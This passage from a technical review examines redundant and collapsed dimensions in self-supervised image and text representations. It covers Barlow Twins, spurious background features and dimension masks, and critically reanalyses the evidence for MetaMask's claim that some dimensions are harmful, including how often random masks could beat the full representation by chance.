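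$$\mathrm{DR} = 1 - \frac{f_{\min}}{d}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the layer and $f_{\min}$ is the smallest number of random dimensions that reaches a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy, averaged over several random draws. The table uses a fraction of 90%. All the networks trained on ImageNet labels, and ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer.

| Share of dimensions that can go | Dimensions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
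|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

A ResNet-18 therefore needs only about 102 of its 512 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and about 51 for pet breeds. The threshold is fairly loose, since a subset with 81% accuracy passes if the full layer reaches 90%. But the results varied little between random draws, so the useful information was spread through the layer rather than concentrated in a few dimensions.

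Random subsets with more than about 20% of a ResNet-50's dimensions did roughly as well as the same number of top principal components, the directions in which a representation varies most. Such subsets therefore capture most of the large variation in the layer. If a spurious background causes large variation, as it did in the toy model of connectivity, a random mask should be especially unlikely to remove it.

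Redundancy also depends on the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with only eight dimensions in its final layer, a probe needed around 90% of them. Many popular encoders are much wider, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Self-supervised training provides similar evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet-100 and kept a random 512 of its projector's 2,048 output dimensions. Linear-probe accuracy fell only from 66.8% to 66.2%.

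Neither experiment tested how masking affected a known spurious feature. Accuracy on a task can also survive masking because the remaining features are good enough, even if no feature is duplicated. Nanda and colleagues found that the small average loss in accuracy from dropping dimensions was concentrated in a few classes. A random mask could therefore seriously harm a rare group while barely changing the average.

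### Training against redundancy

Barlow Twins penalises redundancy directly. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, named it after the neuroscientist H. Barlow, who proposed that the brain recodes redundant sensory signals into independent components. For a batch of images, let $z^A_{b,i}$ be dimension *i* of the projector's output for the first view of image *b*, and let $z^B_{b,j}$ be dimension *j* for the second view. After subtracting each dimension's mean, the method computes the cross-correlation matrix

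$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,i}\, z^B_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,i})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,j})^2}}$$

and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first term falls as each dimension becomes more correlated across the two views, and the second falls as different dimensions become uncorrelated. Zbontar and colleagues found that a weight of λ = 0.005 on the second term worked best. At that weight, ten perfect copies of one feature would add 10 × 9 × 0.005 = 0.45 to the loss.

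Both terms of the loss are necessary. In 300-epoch runs, the full loss gave a linear-probe accuracy of 71.4% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 57.3% without the redundancy term and to 0.1% without the agreement term, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

However, the penalty applies to the projector's output *z*, which has 8,192 dimensions in the standard design, and not to *h*. Ten copies of the bamboo feature in *h* incur no penalty if the projector can turn them into uncorrelated outputs. SimCLR's loss also tends to reduce correlation. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) found that SimCLR's projector outputs were nearly uncorrelated, but the dimensions of *h* were not.

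Applying the penalty to the final layer may not be enough either. Nanda and colleagues tried DeCov, a regulariser that penalises correlated dimensions during supervised training, and various strengths of dropout, which randomly switches dimensions off. Neither changed diffused redundancy much. They tested only one strength of DeCov, so a stronger penalty might have had more effect.

Correlation also misses some forms of redundancy. *Barlow Twins* compares dimensions only two at a time, and *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) addresses this limitation by examining redundancy among larger sets. In the four bird groups, for example, let *c* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *s* be +1 for water and −1 for land. Their product *cs* is +1 when the bird is on its usual background and −1 when it is not. If the four groups are equally common, *c*, *s* and *cs* are pairwise uncorrelated,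 yet any two determine the third.

Suppose a representation has these three dimensions and a mask removes *s*. A linear probe can no longer predict the background, but multiplying *c* by *cs* recovers it exactly. Nearest-neighbour search still separates the backgrounds without the multiplication, because the four groups lie at four different points. The mallard's nearest neighbours are therefore still waterbirds in front of land.

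### Dimensional collapse

Dimensional collapse is an extreme case of redundancy in which a representation has many dimensions but varies in only a few directions. It differs from complete collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector. *Learning to Compress* (2025), which studies text embeddings, describes the collapsed dimensions as linear combinations of a small set of effective dimensions.

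For example, a representation (*s*, *c*, *s* + *c*) has three dimensions but varies in only two directions. Setting the first dimension to zero does not remove the background signal *s*, because a linear probe with weights (0, −1, 1) can recover it by subtracting the second dimension from the third.

Contrastive learning might seem immune to collapse because its negatives push different images apart. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, tested this by training SimCLR on ImageNet and computing the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional output *z*:

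$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar{z})(z_i - \bar{z})^\top$$

Here *N* is the number of images and $\bar{z}$ is their average output. The singular values of this matrix give the variance of the outputs along each principal direction. Several were almost zero, so the outputs did not use all 128 directions.

Jing and colleagues identified two causes by analysing linear networks. One is strong augmentation. In a single-layer network with weights *W*, training changes the weights according to

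$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W\,(\hat{\Sigma}_0 - \hat{\Sigma}_1)$$

where $\hat{\Sigma}_0$ measures variation between images and $\hat{\Sigma}_1$ measures variation caused by augmentation. Suppose that in one direction these variances are 1 and 1.5, and that they stay fixed. The weight in that direction then shrinks in proportion to *e*<sup>−0.5*t*</sup> and eventually vanishes. This could be useful if augmentation disturbed the bamboo more than the bird, but it could equally remove the green of the mallard's head.

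The other cause appears in networks with more than one layer, even when augmentation is weak. Gradient descent aligns neighbouring layers, and each pair of matching singular values then grows at a rate that depends on its current size. If the two values in a pair are equal, the rate is proportional to their cube, so a pair twice as large as another grows eight times as fast. The smallest pairs lag far behind, leaving some directions almost unused.

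The projector protects *h* from much of this. Without one, SimCLR's 2,048-dimensional representation collapsed and its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 51.5%, compared with 61.1% with a linear projector and 66.5% with a nonlinear one. Jing and colleagues then proposed DirectCLR, which computes the contrastive loss on only the first few dimensions of *h* and reached 62.7% without a projector.

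DirectCLR in effect applies a fixed dimension mask inside the loss. The dimensions left out of the loss still carry useful information, because the loss trains an earlier layer and a shortcut connection copies that layer's output into all of *h*. So excluding a dimension from the loss doesn't prevent it from encoding a spurious feature such as the bamboo.

### Dimensions that mix two features

Now suppose that a representation has no copies but mixes a core feature *c* with a spurious feature *s*. The two are independent and have equal variance, and an angle *t* determines how they combine:

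$$z_1 = c\cos t + s\sin t, \qquad z_2 = -c\sin t + s\cos t$$

At *t* = 0, *z*₁ encodes only the bird and *z*₂ only the background, so masking *z*₂ removes the background without losing any information about the bird. At other angles, masking *z*₂ leaves a fraction sin²*t* of the variance of *s* in *z*₁ and removes the same fraction of the variance of *c*.

| Angle *t* | Variance of *s* that remains | Variance of *c* lost |
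|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 7% | 7% |
| 30° | 25% | 25% |
| 45° | 50% | 50% |
| 60° | 75% | 75% |
| 90° | 100% | 100% |

The mask can also make a probe rely more on the background. Before masking, a probe can recover the bird feature exactly at any angle, because *z*₁ cos *t* − *z*₂ sin *t* = *c*. After masking, it has only *z*₁, which combines the bird and background features. Take a mallard with *c* = 1 in an unusually dense bamboo forest with *s* = −2. At 30°, a probe on the full representation can recover *c* = 1 and classify the bird correctly. With *z*₂ masked, the score is 0.87 − 1.00 = −0.13, and the probe misclassifies the mallard as a landbird.

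A rotation in more dimensions can spread a feature so thinly that no single dimension looks like a background detector. Suppose 512 uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance each account for 1/512 of the variance of *s*. A mask that removes 20% of them leaves 80% of that variance recoverable and also removes 20% of the variance of every other feature spread in the same way.

The alternative is to remove a direction. In the two-dimensional example, *s* lies along the unit vector *u* = (sin *t*, cos *t*). Subtracting the representation's component in that direction gives

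$$z' = z - (z \cdot u)\,u = c\,(\cos t, -\sin t)$$

This contains no *s* and keeps all of *c*, whatever the angle. The same operation removes *s* from all ten copies at once, even if each has its own noise, provided *u* has equal entries in those ten dimensions and zeros elsewhere. A dimension mask can remove only directions that coincide with an axis. Linear concept erasure, a family of methods discussed later, can remove a direction at any angle, but someone first has to find the right one.

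### Does training line features up with dimensions?

A mask would do well if training tended to produce *t* = 0. The contrastive loss provides no reason for this because, as in the toy model of connectivity, rotating the outputs doesn't change it. A rotation *R* preserves every dot product:

$$(Rz)^\top (Rz') = z^\top R^\top R z' = z^\top z'$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the same holds for any unconstrained loss that depends only on pairwise similarities or distances, including the losses of most contrastive methods. Such a loss does not favour any particular axes, although the network's architecture or the optimiser still may.

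Barlow Twins computes correlations dimension by dimension, so rotating its outputs can change the loss. The change may favour mixing. Suppose that two outputs are uncorrelated within each view, and that the background agrees across views with correlation 0.9 while the bird agrees with correlation 0.7. If each has its own dimension, the loss is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. If both dimensions mix them at 45°, the diagonal entries are both 0.8 and the off-diagonal entries have size 0.1, so the loss is

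$$2 \times 0.2^2 + 0.005 \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0801$$

The mixed version has the lower loss. More generally, rotating such outputs doesn't change the sum of the diagonal entries or the sum of all the squared entries. When λ is less than 1, the loss is therefore lowest when the diagonal entries are equal, which requires mixing features that survive augmentation to different degrees. This calculation doesn't predict the outcome of training, because a real network can also change which features it records, but it does mean that the redundancy penalty won't reliably separate bird from background.

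Some evidence suggests that the axes of trained networks are not arbitrary. Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on a random subset of dimensions did much better than probes trained on random projections to the same number of dimensions. If the axes were arbitrary, the two should have performed about equally well, unless differences in scale made the projections harder to train on. However, those networks learned from labels, and having some preferred axes is a much weaker property than having one axis per feature.

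Restricting a network to non-negative outputs can break the symmetry. If one image has output (1, 0) and another has output (0, 1), rotating both by 45° gives one of them a negative entry, so the restricted network can't produce the rotated pair. Positive and negative terms also can't cancel in a dot product under this restriction, so two images have zero similarity only if no dimension is active for both.

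Wang and colleagues imposed this restriction on SimCLR by replacing negative projector outputs with zero. About 90% of the dimensions were then zero for a typical image, and images that activated the same dimension were more likely to belong to the same class. Keeping a random quarter of the dimensions now lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, from 68.9% to 64.3% (the paper gives the drop as 5.6). Keeping the quarter with the highest average activation did not lower accuracy. The choice of dimensions mattered more because information was less evenly spread across them.

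They also estimated how much each dimension reveals about an image that the others do not. The top dimension scored 7.43 on their scale, compared with 0.88 for ordinary SimCLR. But the averages over all dimensions were almost identical, at 0.48 and 0.47, so the improvement was concentrated in the leading dimensions.

Their theory proves that the best non-negative solution is unique, apart from reordering and rescaling the dimensions. It assumes that images belong to hidden classes, that the two images in a positive pair are drawn independently from the same class, and that each class has at least one image that belongs to no other class. Each dimension then corresponds to one hidden class. This makes the dimensions easier to interpret, but the hidden classes need not match separate features such as bird and background.

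If the hidden classes are the four bird groups, the solution has one dimension for each combination of bird type and background, such as waterbirds on water, and none for background alone. Masking the two dimensions for land backgrounds would make the mallard in the bamboo forest indistinguishable from a landbird there. The background would still be detectable, because only images on land would have no active dimension. Removing a direction could still work, because the sum of the two waterbird dimensions detects waterbirds on either background.

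A ResNet's representation *h* is already non-negative, because the network's last step averages values after setting negative ones to zero, but its dimensions can still mix features. For example, with *c* and *s* equal to ±1, the representation (3 + *c* + *s*, 3 − *c* + *s*) is positive for all four groups, and both of its dimensions mix bird with background. A projector can separate the two in *z*, so the loss on *z* doesn't discourage this mixing in *h*.

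Factorisation methods outside vision rely on the same geometry. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) explores rotations of matrix factors and notes that the rotated factors may not remain non-negative. It cites the work on contrastive learning but doesn't test whether non-negative encoders separate core from spurious features. Wang and colleagues report average gains of 1.4 points on stylised, corrupted and sketched images, which is encouraging for general robustness but doesn't show whether the encoders separate these features.

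### Uncorrelated dimensions can still be entangled

Decorrelation isn't sufficient for disentanglement, in which each dimension records one feature, although it is sometimes treated as a step towards it. In the rotation example, when *c* and *s* are independent and have equal variance, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are uncorrelated at every angle, including 45°.

With a spurious correlation, the two goals are incompatible. Let *c* and *s* be ±1 as before, and suppose one dimension depends only on *c* and another only on *s*. Any function of a two-valued feature is a straight-line function of it, so the dimensions must have the form *a* + *bc* and *d* + *es*. If neither dimension is constant, then

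$$\mathrm{Corr}(a + bc,\; d + es) = \pm\,\mathrm{Corr}(c, s)$$

If bird (*c*) and background (*s*) are correlated, two uncorrelated dimensions cannot separate them, with one encoding only bird and the other only background. At least one dimension must mix the two.

For example, suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background. The correlation between *c* and *s* is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A representation with one dimension for each would add 2 × 0.005 × 0.9² = 0.0081 to the Barlow Twins loss, even if both dimensions agreed perfectly across views. Replacing *c* with a rescaled version of *c* − 0.9*s* removes this penalty.

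Now suppose a mask correctly removes the dimension that encodes only *s*. The remaining dimension, before rescaling, is *c* − 0.9*s*, so the classifier still depends on background, but in the opposite direction. The value is 0.1 for waterbirds on water and 1.9 for waterbirds on land, and −0.1 for landbirds on land and −1.9 for landbirds on water. The mallard in the forest is now easy to classify, but the 95% of birds on their usual background are so close to the boundary that a little noise can push them across it.

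Continuous features allow more possibilities, because some nonlinear functions of correlated features are uncorrelated. But no decorrelation penalty specifically requires each of these functions to encode only one feature. Balancing the groups would remove the conflict in the bird example, but it requires group labels or a substitute.

### What recent work on collapse adds

Manna and colleagues found that much of the collapse occurs in the last layer. When they trained SimCLR without a projector, the final layer of the encoder lost many directions of variation, while the layer before it hardly changed. Barlow Twins collapsed even more than SimCLR when neither had a projector, although its loss penalises correlation directly. Regularising only the weights of the last layer improved SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet-100 by more than 1%.

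Their evidence also illustrates the difference between dimensions and directions. They prove that, for a linear layer with well-behaved inputs, an output direction *p* collapses exactly when *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*p* = 0, where *W* holds the layer's weights. But the histograms they use to support the explanation show the size of the weights feeding each dimension. These histograms can reveal dead dimensions but not duplicate ones, because two dimensions with identical weights make the output lose a direction even when neither set of weights is small.

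Image-masking methods can collapse too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* that reconstruction implicitly creates positive pairs, because visible parts of different images receive similar representations when they predict similar hidden content. They prove a connection with contrastive learning and add a term that pushes the representations of unrelated images apart. They report better results with linear probes and on unfamiliar data. As in contrastive learning, though, the model could still use bamboo to push two images apart.

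Collapse also depends on the data and the batch size. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) analysed a simplified model that did not collapse when it could classify every example. When they added a small fraction of examples it could not classify, its performance improved early on, but it then slowly collapsed. A mallard in a forest isn't necessarily unclassifiable, since its bill still identifies it. *IConE* (2026) reports near-complete dimensional collapse in existing methods on three-dimensional medical images at batch sizes of one and two, and proposes a method that avoids it.

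Several methods prevent collapse by making the representation vary equally in every direction, a property called isotropy. *Metric-Aware Principal Component Analysis (MAPCA)* (2026) interprets Barlow Twins, VICReg and whitening methods in this way. Jeong, Kim and Hero (*Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, 2025) replace each output vector with a probability distribution and add a penalty that draws these distributions towards a uniform spread over a sphere. They report less dimensional collapse, and accuracy as good as or better than the usual methods achieve.

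A uniform sphere looks the same after any rotation, so this target doesn't favor aligning features with individual dimensions. If a spurious feature such as the background produced the largest variation, principal components might reveal its direction, but they can't when isotropy gives every direction the same variance.

Equal variance removes the background's advantage in size. In the toy model of connectivity, that advantage led a classifier trained without the rare groups to misclassify the mallard in the forest. Rescaling both features to variance 1 changes the mallard's score from −0.24 to 1 − 1 = 0. The classifier no longer favours the background, but a score of 0 still doesn't identify the kind of bird.

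## Are there single dimensions that make a representation worse?

Because of redundancy, an encoder can lose many dimensions with little effect on performance. In arguing for MetaMask, Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that removing some dimensions improves the representation, even after training has reduced redundancy. They support this with two experiments on Barlow Twins, one that varies the width of the projector and one that sets random dimensions of a trained representation to zero.

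### Widening the projector

Zbontar and colleagues found that Barlow Twins kept improving with each wider projector they tried, whereas other methods soon levelled off. This surprised them because the encoder's output *h* stayed at 2,048 dimensions throughout. When Li and colleagues ran the official Barlow Twins code on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy instead rose to a peak as the projector widened, then declined and eventually collapsed.

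They attribute the decline to the limited amount of task-relevant information in an image. As the dimensions share less information, the encoder can represent more in total, but after a certain point it can only add noise. They also acknowledge that the decline fits a broad version of the curse of dimensionality, in which a network with more computation overfits the same number of examples. Such overfitting doesn't require any particular dimension to be harmful.

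Widening the projector also gives the redundancy terms more total weight in the loss. Each of its *D* outputs has one agreement term and *D* − 1 redundancy terms, each with weight λ. At λ = 0.005, the redundancy terms for one output have a combined weight of 41 when *D* is 8,192 and 82 when *D* is 16,384. If Li and colleagues left λ unchanged, their widest projectors trained under a much heavier redundancy penalty, which could have lowered accuracy by itself.

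*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) tuned output width and λ together. It selected 256 outputs, the narrowest of three options, with λ = 0.1632. The combined weight is 0.1632 × 255 = 41.6, almost the same as in the original design with 8,192 outputs. So the best width probably depends on λ, and a curve plotted by varying only one of them is hard to interpret.

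Other results on width are mixed. *TLDR* (2021), which uses the Barlow Twins loss to compress existing representations, confirmed that wide projector outputs help. *Barlow constrained optimization for Visual Question Answering* (2022) reported its best accuracy with only 512 outputs. Its wider outputs were more redundant, with 512 principal components holding about 99% of the variation. Under Li and colleagues' explanation, widening should instead make the dimensions less redundant.

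Even if accuracy does fall beyond some width, the curve can't show that a particular dimension is harmful in any of the encoders, because each point comes from a separately trained encoder.

### Setting random dimensions to zero

The second experiment is more direct because the encoder stays fixed. Li and colleagues took one trained Barlow Twins representation for each dataset and set randomly chosen dimensions to zero, trying many masks at several mask rates. They measured accuracy with nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 and a linear probe on ImageNet. On both datasets, some masked representations scored higher than the full one.

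On average, the mask rates that helped were lower on ImageNet. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions per class. Their CIFAR-10 representation has 512 dimensions for 10 classes (51.2 per class), while their ImageNet representation has 2,048 for 1,000 classes (2.048 per class). On this account, distinguishing 1,000 classes takes up most of the dimensions and leaves few for harmful content.

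Two datasets are too few to establish such a relationship, especially as the size of the representation, the evaluation method and the test images changed along with the ratio of dimensions to classes. Results on redundancy also suggest that the ratio doesn't explain everything. For Nanda and colleagues' ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 and Flowers both have about 20 dimensions per class, yet half the dimensions could be removed on CIFAR-100 and only a fifth on Flowers before a probe lost more than a small amount of accuracy. Because that test allowed a small loss, it doesn't directly count harmful dimensions. A cleaner test would keep the encoder and images fixed and merge CIFAR-100's 100 classes into its 20 official superclasses, which would change only the labels and the ratio.

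### How much could luck explain?

With enough random masks, some will beat the full representation by chance. Barlow Twins scored 85.72% on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. The standard error of that accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8572 \times 0.1428}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.35 \text{ percentage points}$$

This figure measures how much the score would vary between sets of test images. It overstates the uncertainty in comparing a mask with the full representation, because both are tested on the same images and give the same result on most of them. The comparison depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a mask changes whether 200 of the 10,000 test images (2%) are classified correctly, and is harmless, so each change is equally likely to go either way. The standard error of the difference is then √200, or about 14 images, which is 0.14 percentage points.

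The best of several harmless masks will look better than that. The expected maximum of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and for a hundred draws it is 2.51.

| Images that change | Standard error of the gain | Expected best of 10 masks | Expected best of 100 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.15 points | 0.25 points |
| 2% | 0.14 points | 0.22 points | 0.35 points |
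| 5% | 0.22 points | 0.34 points | 0.56 points |

If different masks tend to change the predictions for the same borderline images, their gains are correlated and the expected best gain is smaller. But masks can appear to help even when all of them do slight harm. If each of ten masks truly lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and changes the predictions for 2% of the images, there is still a 56% chance that at least one will score higher than the full representation.

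Li and colleagues report no error bars. They say that earlier papers gave none either, and that results on balanced datasets do not differ too much. But equal class sizes do not remove sampling error.

To test whether luck explains the gains, researchers could choose the best mask on half of the test images and score it on the other half. A mask that removed something harmful would still help on the second half, whereas a lucky one would show no gain on average. With 5,000 images in each half and a mask that changes the outcome for 2% of them, the standard error would be 0.2 points, so a true gain of that size could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the error to 0.05 points would take 80,000 new images. Retraining the encoder could not replace this test, because dimension 37 in one run doesn't correspond to dimension 37 in the next.

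*Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) used this kind of separation with BERT, a language model, searching for the best small sets of dimensions on validation data and then scoring them on test data. On every task but one, the selected sets did about as well as the full representation. This is good evidence that the discarded dimensions were redundant, but not that they were harmful.

### Weak encoders and strong encoders

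In an appendix, Li and colleagues applied random 5% masks to BYOL representations of CIFAR-100 from two encoders, a weak five-layer convolutional network and a strong ResNet-18. They used ten masks for each encoder.

| Encoder | Full representation (%) | Worst of 10 masks (%) | Best of 10 masks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 53.64 | 52.79 | 54.13 |
| ResNet-18 | 60.94 | 60.71 | 61.06 |

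The full-representation scores come from Li and colleagues' main comparisons. They conclude from the narrower range that the ResNet-18 has fewer harmful dimensions. But in both cases the worst mask lowered the score more than the best mask raised it, and removing harmful dimensions should raise scores, not simply widen their range.

The ResNet-18 range is about what chance would produce. Ten normal draws span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a range of 0.35 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.11. Harmless masks would produce the same standard deviation if they changed the classification results for 1.3% of the test images. For the weak encoder, they would have to change the results for about 19% of the images, which seems high for a 5% mask.

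The evaluation method could account for some of that extra variation. In the main comparisons, Li and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify the weak encoders' representations but used nearest neighbours for the ResNet-18. If they did the same here, they trained a new classifier for every mask on the weak encoder, and two training runs can produce classifiers that label many images differently even without a mask. Repeating the runs without a mask would measure this variation.

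### Dropout during training

Li and colleagues also applied dropout to *h*. They trained Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, dropping either the same dimensions from both views of an image or dimensions chosen separately for each view.

| Share of dimensions dropped | Chosen separately for each view (%) | Same in both views (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.72 | – |
| 0.01 | 85.76 | – |
| 0.05 | 86.11 | 31.17 |
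| 0.1 | 85.72 | 37.15 |
| 0.2 | 85.13 | – |
| 0.5 | 81.54 | 31.62 |

The largest gain is 0.39 points, or 39 images, and it is the best result from five dropout rates. If exactly one of two separately trained networks is right on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.32 points, so the gain could be chance. If it is real, regularisation is the natural explanation. Dropout removes different dimensions each time, so it can't single out a harmful one, but it discourages the network from depending on any one dimension.

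The collapse in the last column probably has a different cause. When both views of an image lose the same dimensions, the pattern of zeros matches across the views and differs between images, like the random bits that Chen, Luo and Li added to their training images. A projector can then satisfy the Barlow Twins loss using this pattern alone.

### Noise in nearest-neighbour distances

The gains on CIFAR-10 may also come from removing noise in the distances, which a linear probe can largely ignore. Suppose the first dimension separates waterbirds from landbirds and the second is random. The mallard is at (1, 0), a gull at (1, 3) and a crow at (−1, 0.5). The squared distance from the mallard is 9 to the gull and 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 to the crow, so the mallard's nearest neighbour is a landbird. Setting the second dimension to zero changes the squared distances to 0 and 4, which makes the gull the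 nearest neighbour.

The second dimension is harmful here even though it doesn't encode anything about backgrounds. Also testing the same CIFAR-10 masks with a linear probe would help distinguish the effect of noisy distances from other causes. Li and colleagues used a probe on ImageNet, so distance noise can't explain the gains there. Those gains might be due to chance, or the probe may have overfitted some of the 2,048 dimensions, in which case removing a few would reduce the overfitting.

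### Tests on text embeddings

The largest independent test used text. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, studied six text encoders on 26 retrieval and classification tasks. Removing a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%, and which dimensions were removed made little difference.

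Takeshita and colleagues first tested whether redundancy was the cause. As they trained two encoders further, the dimensions became less correlated, but the share of performance the encoders kept after losing half their dimensions hardly changed. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), by contrast, found that models with more redundant embeddings lost less performance when truncated. Both findings could be correct, because the 2025 paper compared different models, whereas Takeshita and colleagues compared training stages of the same model.

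Takeshita and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time. Of the 1,024 dimensions in the encoder E5-large, 430 each raised average classification performance when removed. They call these degrading dimensions. Every encoder had many of them, and which dimensions were degrading depended on the task. In MPNet, another encoder, 595 of 768 dimensions were degrading for retrieval but only 246 for classification.

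The individual effects were tiny. Removing one dimension of E5-large changed its average classification score of about 0.714 by no more than a few ten-thousandths. If a dimension has almost no effect, removing it will raise the score about half the time, so it is unremarkable that 430 of 1,024 removals did. The high count for MPNet is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 768 comparisons use the same full-representation score. If that score happened to be slightly low, most removals would appear to help.

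The overlap between datasets also looks close to chance. No dimension in any encoder was degrading on all 13 retrieval datasets, while more than 20% of MPNet's dimensions were degrading on five. If each result were a coin toss, about 16% of dimensions would be degrading on exactly five datasets, 21% on exactly six, and almost none on all 13.

Removing many degrading dimensions together gave a stronger result. Sentence-T5 retrieved better than it did with the full representation, and Contriever declined more slowly than under ordinary truncation. However, Takeshita and colleagues appear to have chosen and scored the dimensions on the same datasets, so small chance gains could add up. If 200 removals each raised a retrieval score by 0.0002 by chance, and the gains were additive, the total would be 0.04, or about 8% of Sentence-T5's score of 0.489. They also say that the cause of degrading dimensions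 is unknown and that they didn't test combinations systematically.

### A learned mask for video

*Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning* (Pallotta, Raoufi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the selection problem by learning a mask on one kind of data and testing it on others. The experiment used two frozen video encoders, V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2, and 600 videos generated by a text-to-video model, three for each of 200 prompts. Half of the prompts described common scenes and half specialised ones, such as surgery or microscopy, for which the generated videos varied more.

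They then learned one weight between 0 and 1 for each dimension. They trained the weights to make two videos from the same common prompt similar, and two videos from the same specialised prompt dissimilar. Setting weights of 0.5 or less to zero and the rest to one left V-JEPA with 329 of its 1,024 dimensions.

One test used a video generator fine-tuned on driving footage. Given an unfamiliar starting image, such a generator tends to produce videos that differ from each other, so low similarity suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The table gives the AUC for recognising unfamiliar images, averaged over four datasets. The first method compares two videos generated from the same image, and the second adds noise to one video and regenerates it.

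| AUC (%) | V-JEPA, two videos | V-JEPA, regenerated | VideoMAEv2, two videos | VideoMAEv2, regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 71.75 | 75.49 | 68.96 | 75.66 |
| Random mask of the same size | 70.91 | 72.68 | 67.84 | 74.73 |
| Learned mask | 81.73 | 89.65 | 70.45 | 77.69 |

Random masks lowered the average in every case, so removing dimensions did not help by itself. The learned mask's gains on V-JEPA are far too large to be luck in choosing among masks. These gains are much better evidence than the random-mask results that some groups of dimensions can make a representation worse for a particular use.

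The gains partly reflect what the mask learned. Surgery was among the specialised topics in training, and V-JEPA gained most on surgical videos under the two-video method, 14 points compared with 8 to 9 on the other three datasets. The changes on video retrieval were smaller and less consistent. The same kind of mask raised V-JEPA's score on one dataset from 40.82% to 41.34% but lowered VideoMAEv2's on another from 46.94% to 46.39%. All these tests compare representations by cosine similarity without a trained probe, so much of the benefit could come from suppressing dimensions that merely add noise to the comparison.

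The mask improved similarity without discarding the setting, at least as measured by agreement with human ratings. Pallotta and colleagues compared V-JEPA's similarity scores for pairs of videos with human ratings of those pairs. After masking, the correlation rose from 33.4 to 39.4 for the main subjects (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement) and from 49.3 to 50.5 for location.

### Harmful dimensions and spurious dimensions

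Removing a spurious dimension can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the mix of test images. Suppose a classifier uses both the bird and bamboo dimensions, and masking the bamboo dimension has the following effect.

| Accuracy (%) | Bamboo dimension kept | Bamboo dimension masked |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on their usual background | 99 | 94 |
| Birds on the other background | 60 | 94 |
| Average with a 95-to-5 split | 97.05 | 94 |
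| Average with an even split | 79.5 | 94 |

With the 95-to-5 split, masking the dimension lowers average accuracy by three points, so the dimension counts as helpful. With an even split, masking raises average accuracy by 14.5 points, so the same dimension counts as harmful. It switches from helpful to harmful when about 13% of birds (5 in 39) are on the other background. Masking raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 94% with either split.

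For their random-mask experiments, Li and colleagues report average accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, without separate scores for images with unusual backgrounds. A mask that scores well by this measure may have removed noise, a spurious feature or nothing important. If fewer than 13% of the test images broke the usual pattern, as in the bird example, choosing masks by average accuracy would favour those that kept the bamboo dimension.

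## How does MetaMask learn a dimension mask, and does its theory hold?

Li and colleagues train MetaMask's mask with the contrastive loss because they have no labels to measure accuracy. They adjust each dimension's weight in the direction that would make the encoder match views better after one more training step. The method therefore assumes that the dimensions that help to match views are also the ones that later tasks need.

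### One training iteration

The mask ω holds one weight for each dimension of the representation *h*. With a ResNet-18 this adds 512 numbers to a network of 24.6 million parameters. The masked representation is

$$\tilde{h} = \omega \otimes h = (\omega_1 h_1,\; \omega_2 h_2,\; \ldots,\; \omega_D h_D)$$

Two separate projectors receive $\tilde{h}$. The Barlow Twins loss, $\mathcal{L}_{drr}$, applies to the output of one, and the contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_{con}$, applies to the output of the other. Each iteration has four steps:

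1. Draw a batch of images and make their views.
2. Hold the mask fixed, and update the encoder and both projectors to lower $\mathcal{L}_{drr} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{con}$, where α sets the balance between the two losses.
3. Work out what the encoder and the contrastive projector would become after one further gradient step on the contrastive loss alone. These trial values are temporary, and the real networks keep their own.
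4. Compute the contrastive loss again with the trial values, and change the mask in the direction that lowers it.

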